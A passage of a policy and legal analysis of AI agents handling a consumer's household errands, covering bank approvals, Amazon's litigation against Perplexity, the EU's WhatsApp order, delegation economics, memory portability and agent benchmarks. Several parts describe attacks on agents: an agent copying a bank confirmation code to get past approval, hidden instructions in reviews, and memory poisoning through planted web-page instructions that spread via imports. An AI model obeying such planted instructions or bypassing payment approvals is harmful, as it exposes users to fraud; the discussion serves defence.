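The last row of the table needs particular care because an agent that operates apps and reads the screen could start a payment in the bank's app and copy the confirmation code from a text message. Banks can reduce this risk by asking for a fingerprint or a face scan, which an agent cannot supply by tapping. Certifiers should also check that assistants stop and hand the phone back when a bank asks for approval.

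In the supermarket's app, the agent would use the woman's own login and saved card. Google would have to let a certified agent tap the order button, but the Android decision does not change the supermarket's terms, which may forbid automated orders.

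## Working inside online accounts when the platform objects

Outside banking, no EU law clearly entitles the woman to have software operate her accounts. Whether an agent can do so depends on the shop's contract and technical defences and, if the dispute reaches court, on how judges apply laws written before AI agents existed.

### How platforms restrict agents

A platform that offers an API can control agents through prices, quotas and approval requirements. An agent limited to one request a day can look for forgotten subscriptions, but it checks too rarely to catch a brief discount. Approval requirements let the platform examine developers before they connect. These reviews became stricter after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users through another developer's app.

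Most shops have no API for their customers' agents, so an agent has to use the website, where the terms of use apply. In November 2025, Amazon's terms prohibited "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). That wording describes software that copies thousands of product pages better than an agent that buys one bottle of detergent, but Amazon also has a separate section on agents that is harder to dispute.

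Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves could help both sides. A shop that recognises an agent can watch it for signs of fraud or admit only the agents it trusts, and common identification standards would make this easier. But the shop can also block all agents, which gives developers a reason not to identify theirs.

Amazon backs up its terms with technical measures. In August 2025, it added crawlers from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others to its robots.txt, as Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* reported. This public file lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, so it works only if their operators comply. On 19 August, Amazon also put up a barrier to keep Perplexity's Comet agent out of customers' accounts, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

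Amazon used both its contract and a technical block against Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked Muse over security, privacy and transparency concerns. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up stating that access by "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta had declined.

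According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Both statements could be true, because a system can keep a password without showing it to the AI model, but the customer would still be trusting Meta with her Amazon password.

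### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court case on AI agents working in customer accounts began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to access its store, and repeated this after the launch.

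Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to a website to describe itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when a customer had activated an agent, and Amazon could have used such a string to block the Assistant. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass is unlawful even if it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" and a danger to users' freedom to choose an assistant.

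Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information as a result. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The judge had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and she treated Amazon's refusal as decisive. The order barred Perplexity from accessing "Amazon's protected computer systems using AI agents", according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State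 Federal Law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the order never took effect because the appeals court paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal.

Several outside groups filed briefs in the case. One brief, from the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information with automated tools (summarised in Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed another with Mozilla and others, explaining which computers exchange data when someone uses the Assistant. The appeals court later quoted that explanation as the clearest it had received.

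#### The August ruling

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel.

The reasoning depends on how the Assistant works. Suppose an American customer asks it to find water filters. Comet runs on her computer and loads the page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next, and the Assistant carries these out in her browser. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon.

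The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this without authorisation, which means a person or a company, so the Assistant itself could not break it. The panel held that Perplexity probably had not used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. The user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant as her tool, and Perplexity did not gain entry merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

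Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct them. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon's argument is somewhat persuasive, since Safari does not choose what to buy. But the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

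#### The contrast with Power Ventures

The main precedent in Amazon's favour was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Its promotional campaign triggered messages to users' friends inside Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held it liable. Under the resulting rule, as summarised in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have voluntarily shared their logins.

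Smith did not overrule that decision. He noted that the earlier judges had assumed Power Ventures accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether that access was authorised. They had also described the company itself as reaching Facebook's computers, whereas Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. A platform can therefore still revoke a company's access under the CFAA, but it first has to show that the company, not just its user, accessed the platform.

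Perplexity had a precedent of its own in a 2022 district court finding that a browser extension made by BrandTotal had not accessed Facebook's servers, because it only recorded data that Facebook had already sent to users. The precedent is imperfect because the Assistant also moves around the site and can place orders.

#### The security evidence

An injunction also requires evidence of likely harm, and the panel found Amazon's evidence weak. Amazon said security researchers had confirmed the risks of using Comet. Perplexity replied that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce those risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon.

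Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, product or delivery method. The panel considered this harm too abstract, partly because customers who had chosen to use the Assistant might blame it, rather than Amazon, for a bad purchase.

The panel was assessing whether Amazon had justified an urgent order, so its view of the evidence does not show that shopping agents are safe. Amazon could have made a stronger case by testing the Assistant on its own site, for example by trying to make it order the wrong product through instructions hidden in a review.

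In August, Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that its ruling would dominate an area with little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### Agents outside the ruling

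The ruling covers the Assistant as described in the evidence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the result could change if the provider's servers communicate directly with the website or the provider exercises more control over the agent.

| Agent design | What contacts the shop | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in a browser on the user's computer and follows her request | Her computer | Probably protected, if the facts match Comet's |
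| Runs in a browser on the provider's servers | The provider's servers | Outside the ruling and closer to *Power Ventures* |
| Runs on her computer, but the provider controls it more closely than Perplexity did | Her computer | Undecided |

Muse appears to belong in the second row. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so its requests to Amazon would normally come from Meta's servers. An agent that taps through a shop's app on the user's own phone, as Google will have to allow on Android, looks more like Comet.

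The legal distinction between agents on the provider's servers and agents on the user's computer has little to do with safety. An agent on the provider's servers has less legal protection, though it may be easier to isolate from the user's private files. A developer that moved its agent onto customers' devices to reduce its legal risk could make the agent more dangerous to those customers.

It is also unclear how much control makes a provider responsible. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), internet law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine how providers help their users and to hold a provider responsible once its help crosses some "currently invisible line." He warns that this will lead to inconsistent rulings and high legal costs. Large companies can pay those costs more easily than start-ups can.

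### Contract and tort claims

The ruling leaves Amazon free to sue on other grounds. The panel said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of wrongful harm outside contracts. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon soon shifted its argument from hacking law to contract law. Constantin reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. That accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it, because the August ruling depended on facts about how the system worked.

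A contract claim is awkward for Amazon because its customers are the ones who accept its conditions when they shop. If using an agent breaks those conditions, the customer is the obvious one to hold responsible. Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since a court that treats them as the ones accessing Amazon may also find that they broke its rules. He thinks it would be bad for ordinary people to have to check the terms of every service before using it. He also recognises that server operators need to be able to keep hostile visitors out, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

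Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer for using an agent to save a few minutes buying detergent. It is more likely to close or restrict her account, and she could then lose her subscriptions and easy access to past orders.

The American ruling does not bind courts in France, where the woman lives. France has its own criminal offence of fraudulently accessing a computer system, and a French judge could disagree about who accesses an online store. The judge would also have to consider the European store's terms and whether any ban on agents was fair to consumers under EU law.

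### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

European competition law can override a platform's terms, as it did with Meta's WhatsApp. Businesses use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their systems to WhatsApp and talk to customers there. AI companies used it too. Until January 2026, people could chat on WhatsApp with assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026).

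On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's API. When the ban took effect on 15 January 2026, Meta AI was the only such assistant left on WhatsApp. The European Commission had opened an antitrust investigation in December, and on 4 March Meta agreed to readmit rivals for a fee. In May, it offered them one month free, according to *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (Hancock, 2026).

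These offers did not satisfy the Commission. On 9 June, it ordered Meta to restore within five working days the terms that applied before 15 October, including free access. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

The Commission can impose a temporary order of this kind only if there is an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. According to its press release, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta has apparently been dominant in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. The Commission treated the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. It considered the fee equivalent to the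 ban because it was so high. It saw the risk as urgent because the AI market moves so fast that smaller assistants could disappear before the investigation was over.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that it let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, because messages cost money to carry and OpenAI can afford to pay. A lower fee might have met both concerns. But the order only restores terms Meta had chosen itself, and a favourable judgment in 2029 could not bring back the users a start-up lost when it had to leave WhatsApp.

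In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it.

The order secures AI companies' access to customers but does not cover customers letting an assistant act for them, so it is of limited help to the woman. She can send a photo of her gas bill to a rival assistant in a WhatsApp chat and ask whether the price is reasonable. Because the assistant is only another contact, it cannot read her messages from the energy supplier or reply in her name.

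The same approach would also be hard to use against most shops, because the rule against abuse of dominance does not apply to a supermarket with plenty of competitors. The Commission also relied on Meta having already opened the API to others, so a platform that has never let agents in would be harder to challenge on that basis. This may discourage some platforms from opening an interface at all.

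### The case for a right to delegate

The argument for a legal right to delegate is that an agent gains no powers that the account holder lacks. A shop that forbids the woman's agent from ordering detergent is restricting how she uses her own account, possibly to protect the shop's assistant from competition.

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson likened shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. But a delivery app is a business that lists the restaurant's food and takes orders from the public. An agent that signs in as an existing customer is more like someone the customer sends to the restaurant with an order.

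Platforms still have serious reasons to object. Agents can load far more pages than people do, which costs money, though limits on the number of requests would deal with most of this problem. In the Perplexity case, Amazon's evidence of cost was the hours its staff spent detecting and blocking Comet, which is weak evidence of what serving the agent would have cost.

Fraud is a better reason for caution. Shops detect stolen accounts partly from unusual behaviour, such as a customer suddenly moving through the site much faster than before. A customer's own agent can look exactly like a thief's software. If millions of customers use agents, shops have to ignore some of these signs or block many legitimate orders. Identifying agents would help if thieves could not easily impersonate a trusted one.

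Advertising gives Amazon a strong commercial motive to object to agents. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in a year, around 10% of its total revenue. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable detergent skips the sponsored products, so Amazon would lose money and might respond by raising prices or charging for agent access. But that loss is not a safety problem, and avoiding the advertisements benefits a woman trying to cut her spending.

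Liability for an agent's mistakes is less settled. Amazon's conditions make the customer responsible for what happens in her account, but the shop still has to handle the return if her agent buys forty filters by mistake. She may also ask her bank to reverse the payment. A right to delegate would need to specify when the agent's provider pays for such mistakes, because otherwise the customer and the shop would bear the cost of errors by a product that neither of them built.

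### The "Delegation Rights" model

Zhang and Xu analyse these interests with an incomplete-contracts model, an economic model in which people cannot agree in advance on how to handle every future situation. A user, an agent provider and a platform each make investments that are useful mainly for their relationship. The user sets up her preferences, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform improves its security and infrastructure. They bargain over the benefits only after making these investments.

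The order matters because an investment is hard to recover once made. A platform that can block the agent can wait until the agent's provider has spent the money and then demand a large share of the gains. Economists call this hold-up. A provider that expects hold-up will invest less or stay out of the market.

The model divides the gains by Shapley value, which gives each of the three parties the average of what it adds across every order in which they could join the deal. Suppose an agent working with a shop's cooperation creates €24 of value, but the provider must first spend €9 adapting the agent to the shop. The agent could also cause €4 of harm to other people, which the provider could prevent with a €1 safeguard.

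If the shop can veto the agent, it can't operate unless all three agree, so each gets €8. The provider would have to invest €9 and lose €1, so it does not build the agent. Suppose instead that the user has a right to delegate, and that she and the provider can create €18 without the shop. The shop then adds €6 if it joins last, as it does in two of the six possible orders, and nothing otherwise. It gets its average contribution of €2, and the user and the provider get €11 each. The provider now builds the agent but skips the safeguard, because the harm falls on other people.

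| Who controls delegation | Provider's share before costs | What the provider does | Total benefit after costs and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | €8 | Does not build the agent | €0 |
| The user | €11 | Builds it without the safeguard | €11 |
| A certification scheme that requires the safeguard | €11 | Builds it with the safeguard | €14 |

The last row corresponds to what Zhang and Xu call certified delegation. An agent that meets verifiable standards gets protected access, and the platform can refuse one that does not. The standards include requirements on user authorisation, security, request limits, how much data the agent collects, and auditable records.

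They find that platform control leads users and providers to invest too little. User control reduces that problem but leaves providers with too little reason to prevent harm to others. Certification can improve on both, but the best arrangement varies. User control is more attractive when most of the value comes from the user's effort and the agent's abilities, and platform control when the main concern is protecting infrastructure, identities or other people's private information. A shopping account is probably closer to the first case and a social network to the second, since every social network account contains other people's messages.

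The model shows why a veto can be costly, but it does not measure the cost at Amazon or any other company. The paper's simulations use illustrative values. The result in favour of certification also depends on how well the certifier can tell safe agents from unsafe ones and on how much certification costs. In the example above, a certification fee of more than €1 would stop the provider from building the agent. A shop whose share falls from €8 to €2 also has less reason to invest in making agents work well.

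As with Google's certificates for Android, much depends on who runs the scheme. If an independent certifier ran it, Amazon could still exclude Muse for mishandling passwords if the certifier confirmed the problem, but could no longer exclude it simply for being an agent.

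## Moving a user's history from one agent to another

After a few weeks, the woman's agent has a record of which bills she tends to pay late, which rooms she heats and which brands she refuses to buy. If she wants to try a different agent, she faces the same problem she had with her insurer and the supermarket, but now the agent's provider holds her data.

### What an agent accumulates

Past conversations are the most obvious part of a user's history. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are facts the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it kept because they seemed useful. Custom instructions are standing directions the user writes. ChatGPT also derives information from past chats and revises it over time. Users can read and correct a summary of what it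 remembers, but the summary leaves out some details ChatGPT can use.

An agent that carries out tasks also builds up working arrangements. The woman has connected it to her accounts, corrected its mistakes and taught it routines, such as checking energy tariffs each month and ignoring any contract with an exit fee. A new agent could learn her budget by asking, but it would take longer to find out that her landlord wants a copy of every energy contract, because she may not think to mention it.

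### What she can export and import today

ChatGPT users with personal accounts can export their data from the settings menu or through a privacy portal. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file with conversations in JSON and "other relevant account data", but doesn't specify whether that includes saved memories. The file can take up to seven days to arrive. For exports requested in the settings menu, the download link expires after 24 hours and works only for someone signed in to the same account. Members of business workspaces cannot export their own data and have to ask the workspace owner.

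Exporting a chat history is easier than using it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that a user can upload old conversations to a new account, but only as reference material within a single chat. Her memories, custom instructions and settings do not transfer, even though both accounts are with the same company.

Claude and Gemini also let users export conversations. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* describes how individual users can export their chats and account data, which they must request on the web or in the desktop app. *Download your Gemini Apps data* directs users to Takeout, Google's general export tool, where they tick one box for their customised assistants and another for their chats and uploads.

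For memories, the companies use a cruder method. The user pastes a ready-made prompt into her old assistant, which lists what it knows about her, and she copies the answer into the new one. In December 2025, Bendinelli wrote in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* (2025) that no major chatbot allowed imports. But Anthropic was promoting its import tool by March 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), and Gemini offered something similar in France from May.

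In some countries, Google's tool can also import a full chat history. *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes uploading files of up to 5 GB each, so that users can continue old conversations in Gemini. In April that page still excluded the European Economic Area, and the French opinion mentions only the pasted memories, so the woman may not be able to bring her full history.

The new agent may also fail to keep some of the memories a user pastes in. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls imports "experimental" and warns that Claude's memory is meant to focus on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. Most of what the woman's agent has stored about her household is unrelated to work.

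### Provided or inferred

Article 20 of the GDPR covers data a person has provided but not data a company has inferred about them, and an AI agent often mixes the two in one sentence.

| What the agent holds | Example | Portable under Article 20? | How she can move it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her messages, files and instructions | "Never sign me up for more than a year" | Yes | Export the chats, copy the instructions |
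| The agent's replies | A comparison of three gas tariffs | Doubtful | Usually in the chat export |
| Memories she dictated | She works from home on Fridays | Yes | Ask the agent to list them |
| The agent's conclusions | She will accept poor service to save money | No | Ask the agent, which may leave some out |
| Records of its actions | It cancelled a streaming service on 3 December | Probably | Partly, if the chats mention them |
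| Connected accounts | Gmail, read access only | Her settings probably, the login no | Connect each account again |
| Learned routines | Check tariffs monthly, skip exit fees | Her corrections yes, the finished routine probably not | Ask the agent to write them out |

Memories that the agent decides to write itself are the hardest to classify. Suppose the woman mentions that her mother has moved in, and the agent saves "cares for an elderly parent". She provided the fact that her mother moved in, but the agent guessed that her mother is elderly and that she cares for her. The memory is also personal data about her mother, whose rights the transfer must not harm. The regulators' 2017 guidelines do not address a case like this.

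She can also use the access right in Article 15 to request the conclusions, but the provider then has a month to answer. The pasted prompt is far quicker and works regardless of the legal distinction. However, the answer comes from an AI model, which can omit things or make them up, and she has no complete list to check it against.

The Digital Markets Act would give her a stronger right if it applied, because it requires continuous portability. Users could then keep several assistants supplied with the same information and judge them on quality, as Bendinelli points out. However, when Bendinelli wrote, the European Commission had not designated any AI assistant under the act. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users worldwide and probably exceeded the act's user thresholds, but designation also depends on which category of service it belongs to. The Commission has designated Google as a gatekeeper,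 but not for Gemini.

Connections to other services should be easier to move than they are. Most assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed, so a list of connections could in principle move to a new agent, along with limits such as "read emails but do not send them". The logins should not move, because having to approve each account again lets the woman leave out the ones the new agent does not need.

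### What the French authority found

In the French opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence concludes that using two AI agents side by side does not mean a person can easily replace one with the other. Many people already use several agents because free versions make this cheap and some agents are better at particular jobs. This seems to make lock-in unlikely, but someone who switches loses her past conversations and the project spaces that store her working rules, and the new agent's answers are worse without them.

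The authority expects the problem to grow as agents do more. Each time a user grants access to an app, corrects an error or states a preference, her current agent becomes more useful and harder to replace. To switch, companies also have to retrain staff and rebuild connections to their own systems, and some have signed multi-year contracts.

It describes the new import tools as welcome but lists three weaknesses. The tools are voluntary. A provider could block them by instructing its assistant not to answer the export prompt. They also suit a complete move better than everyday use of two agents, because the copy starts to go out of date as soon as the user makes it.

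A separate passage on shopping describes another way an agent's history can work against its user. An agent that automatically reorders the same detergent may never check whether a cheaper one has appeared. If it originally chose that detergent because the seller was a partner of the agent's provider, the bias continues with every order. Moving the user's history to a new agent would not necessarily help, since the import may record the old agent's choice as her own preference.

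The Autorité de la concurrence recommends that users be able to switch "without significant loss of information or functionality", including through effective portability between agents. The wording is useful because it covers functions as well as files. But the authority only invites companies to do this and has not ordered anyone to. It prefers guidelines to new legislation for now, and wants any new rules to come from the EU.

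The findings rest on hearings and about 40 responses to a consultation, many from companies with a stake in the outcome. The opinion does not measure how many people wanted to switch but gave up. It makes a good case that lock-in is likely to develop, but a weaker case that lock-in already keeps many people from leaving.

### Developers who cannot take their records with them

Lock-in also affects the companies that build specialised agents. A small developer might offer a heating agent through a large AI platform, which supplies customers and passes tasks to the agent. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models what happens when the platform can change its terms after the developer has invested.

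The developer builds connections to thermostats, tests them and accumulates a record of completed tasks. Much of the value of that work depends on staying on the platform, which can later raise its fees or send customers to its own heating agent. In Zhang and Xu's model of delegation, the same hold-up problem discourages investment.

In the basic version of the model, the platform takes everything except what the developer could earn by leaving. If that outside return is r per unit of investment and investing e units costs ce²/2, the developer chooses e = r/c. Portability raises r because the developer can take more of its record elsewhere. With the paper's illustrative numbers, investment is 0.2 units when no records can move and 0.7 at maximum portability.

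Developers also underinvest because some of the benefit of improving an agent goes to others. Suppose one agent finds the right energy tariff 90% of the time and another completes the payment 60% of the time. Together they succeed in 54% of cases. If the payment agent improves to 80%, the combined rate rises to 72%, but its developer may not be paid for the extra tariff switches. Portability does not correct this underinvestment, so Xie suggests separate payments for agents that make others more productive.

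A platform may choose some portability without being forced to. It gives up part of its power over developers, and in return they build more, which brings in more business. In the numerical example, the platform's most profitable level of portability is 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and investment is then about 0.41 units, twice as much as without portability. The best level for society is higher there, but it can be lower than the platform's if moving records causes enough duplicated work or security problems.

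Moving a user's history works only if the new platform accepts the record. If the old platform exports 80% of it and the new one recognises half of that, only 40% counts. Each platform has to spend money on a system that is worthless unless the other builds one too, so both may do nothing even when both would gain. An agreement to recognise each other's records could solve this.

Xie's proposed record, a "capability passport", would state which tasks an agent has performed, with which version of the AI model and tools, what it was authorised to do, who tested it and how, and when the evidence expires. The issuer could revoke the passport. A single score would be less useful, because an agent that was good at booking trains last year may be bad at paying bills after a change of model.

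The passport would also let platforms remove unsafe agents, which a promise of fixed terms might prevent. But the model is not based on data from real platforms, and it concerns developers' records. It does not give anyone a claim to the woman's memories, which Xie would leave where they are unless she consents to moving them.

### Leaving a careless provider

If the woman's provider leaks her emails or lets its agent pay a fake invoice, her most direct response is to leave. A provider has more reason to prevent such failures if its customers can leave easily. Lock-in weakens that incentive, especially in a market where three companies have most of the users.

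The threat of leaving works only for faults that customers notice. Few people can tell whether an agent resists prompt injection until it fails, so they may choose on speed and convenience. An agent that asks for approval before every payment is safer but more annoying than one that does not, and easy switching could draw users to the less safe one. Published test results and incident reports would make the threat of leaving more useful for safety.

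Switching agents also does not delete the data the old provider holds. Google says that downloading Gemini data does not remove it from its servers. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it, so the user has to delete both, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If the user forgets to delete the old data, both companies hold her profile. The new provider may also use it in new ways. Google, for example, uses imported chats to improve its services, which includes training AI models.

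### What an imported memory can carry

A memory file is more revealing than most of the data it came from. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) advertises the transfer of "key preferences, relationships, and personal context", and Anthropic's export prompt asks for the user's name, location, job, family and interests. A thief who stole the woman's chat history would have to search through months of messages about bills and recipes, while the memory file would provide a summary well suited to impersonating her or writing a convincing fraudulent message.

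OpenAI's expiring link and sign-in requirement give a user's full export some protection. Pasting in a prompt that asks the assistant to list everything it has stored about the user requires no comparable check, so anyone who finds the user's laptop open could do it in a minute. A provider could require a password or fingerprint before its assistant answers such a prompt, which would barely slow down an honest user.

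The file can also be wrong. The old agent may have misunderstood her or kept a fact that is no longer true, and the new agent can't check the file against the original conversations. A mistaken note that she likes oat milk is harmless, but one that she "approves all invoices from the plumber" could cost her money if the new agent can make payments.

Outsiders can plant notes in an agent's memory. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document or web page could make ChatGPT save false memories, which then influenced later conversations. He got a similar result with Gemini in 2025. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that more than 30 companies had tried a milder version, using links with instructions for a visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's figure counts attempts, so it does not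 show how often they worked.

None of these cases involved an imported file, but an import could spread the damage. An ordinary prompt injection may end with the conversation, while one saved as a memory can return whenever the agent uses that memory. If the user then switches agents, she pastes the memory into the new one herself, and the new provider never sees the web page it came from. Bendinelli thinks the security risks of imports are probably no worse than those AI companies already handle. This seems right about the type of attack, but it gives too little weight to how long a planted memory can last.

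Blocking imports would be excessive, since she could still type the same facts by hand. Claude stores an import as separate entries that the user can review, which helps if she reads them. A new agent should also treat imported text as information about her and never as permission to act. The note about the plumber would then have no effect until she approved it again. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services, which makes it harder for a planted instruction to send her data to someone else. It also restricts the connections an agent needs to run her errand.

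## Measuring how far the barriers hold agents back

In December 2026, an agent has some way to do most steps of the household errand. The table assumes the woman has an Android phone and a Gmail address, and that her agent's developer already works with a licensed payment company and has passed Amazon's checks. The waits of a few minutes are estimates, while the longer ones come from the rules.

| Step | Route | Wait | Agent's access | Where she must act | Main obstacle |
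|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read bank payments | Open banking | Minutes | Read | Authenticates, and again after 180 days | Law |
| Pay a new energy supplier | Open banking | Minutes | Write | Approves the amount and payee | Law |
| Stop a standing order | Her bank's own app | Minutes | None | Does it herself | Law |
| Read room temperatures | Data Act request | No fixed deadline | Read | Makes the request, agrees a contract | Company |
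| Lower the heating | Manufacturer's command interface, if it has one | Minutes | Write | Connects it, or changes the schedule herself | Law and company |
| Read Amazon orders | DMA portability API | Minutes | Read | Logs in, chooses the data | Company |
| Buy cheaper detergent | Agent in her browser | Minutes, if the shop lets it in | Write | Approves the basket and payment | Company |
| Get files from the insurer and mobile operator | GDPR request | Up to one month, or three | Read | Confirms her identity if asked | Law |
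| Send a cancellation | Connection to Gmail | Minutes | Write | Connects the account, checks the message | Agent |
| Operate other apps on her phone | New Android features | Until August 2027 | Read and write | Gives consent | Company |

The agent can do most of its reading within the month, but changing things is harder. She has to act at least once in every row, usually by logging in or approving something.

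Some of the legal obstacles are checks or waiting periods, such as strong authentication and the GDPR's one-month deadline. Others are missing rights, such as the right to control the heating or cancel a standing order through an agent. Companies are responsible for the remaining bans, missing interfaces and reserved Android features.

Only one row lists the agent as the main obstacle, because a list of routes shows where an agent can get in but little about how well it works once inside. Experiments can separate the effect of limited access from the effect of the agent's own limits.

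### Failures with no barriers in the way

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates one fictional user's computer, with 17 web apps already logged in. The apps include a bank, a mailbox and several shops, and contain 1,812 bank transactions and 2,398 emails. The researchers wrote 184 tasks based on real requests to personal assistants, such as working out how much the user sends to friends each month.

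Claude Opus 4.6, the best of six models, met every requirement in 55.4% of the tasks and in 36% of the tasks that involved seven or more apps. No login page or bot check could have caused these failures, so they are a fair measure of the agent's own errors, at least with the models of early 2026.

Newer models do better, especially on short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% on a standard set of desktop tasks, using only the screen. Long tasks are still difficult. In Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, where about 70% of the tasks take a person more than an hour, Claude Opus 5 fully completes 44.33% of tasks and scores 77.67% with partial credit. A partly finished task is still useful if the agent tells the user what is missing.

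### Failures on live websites

Tests on real websites reintroduce the barriers. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms, including purchases, bookings and job applications. The benchmark's software intercepted the final request in each task, so no order or application went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and all eight models failed on 68 of the 153.

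The researchers then examined 26 of Sonnet's failures. Anti-bot checks contributed to eight, and trouble with logging in or signing up contributed to five. The other causes were the agent's own mistakes: it stopped before the final step in seven runs, chose the wrong version of a product in four, got stuck in a loop in three and invented details in two. Some runs had more than one cause.

Access barriers therefore contributed to at most half of the sampled failures. If the sample is typical, they contributed to failure in up to a third of all tasks, which is about the share the agent completed. The share affected by barriers could well be higher for the household errand, because ClawBench left out tasks that require a code sent to a phone or a government ID check.

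In *WebFovea* (2026), outside obstacles caused more failures than the agent's own errors did. The agent answered about 55 of 100 live-site tasks correctly, counting the best result from several runs. Sixteen sites were unreachable from the researchers' network, and six tasks had structural obstacles, such as picture puzzles meant to keep software out. The agent's own errors caused about seven failures, and most of the remaining failures involved outdated reference answers. Some of the unreachable sites might have opened from a home in France.

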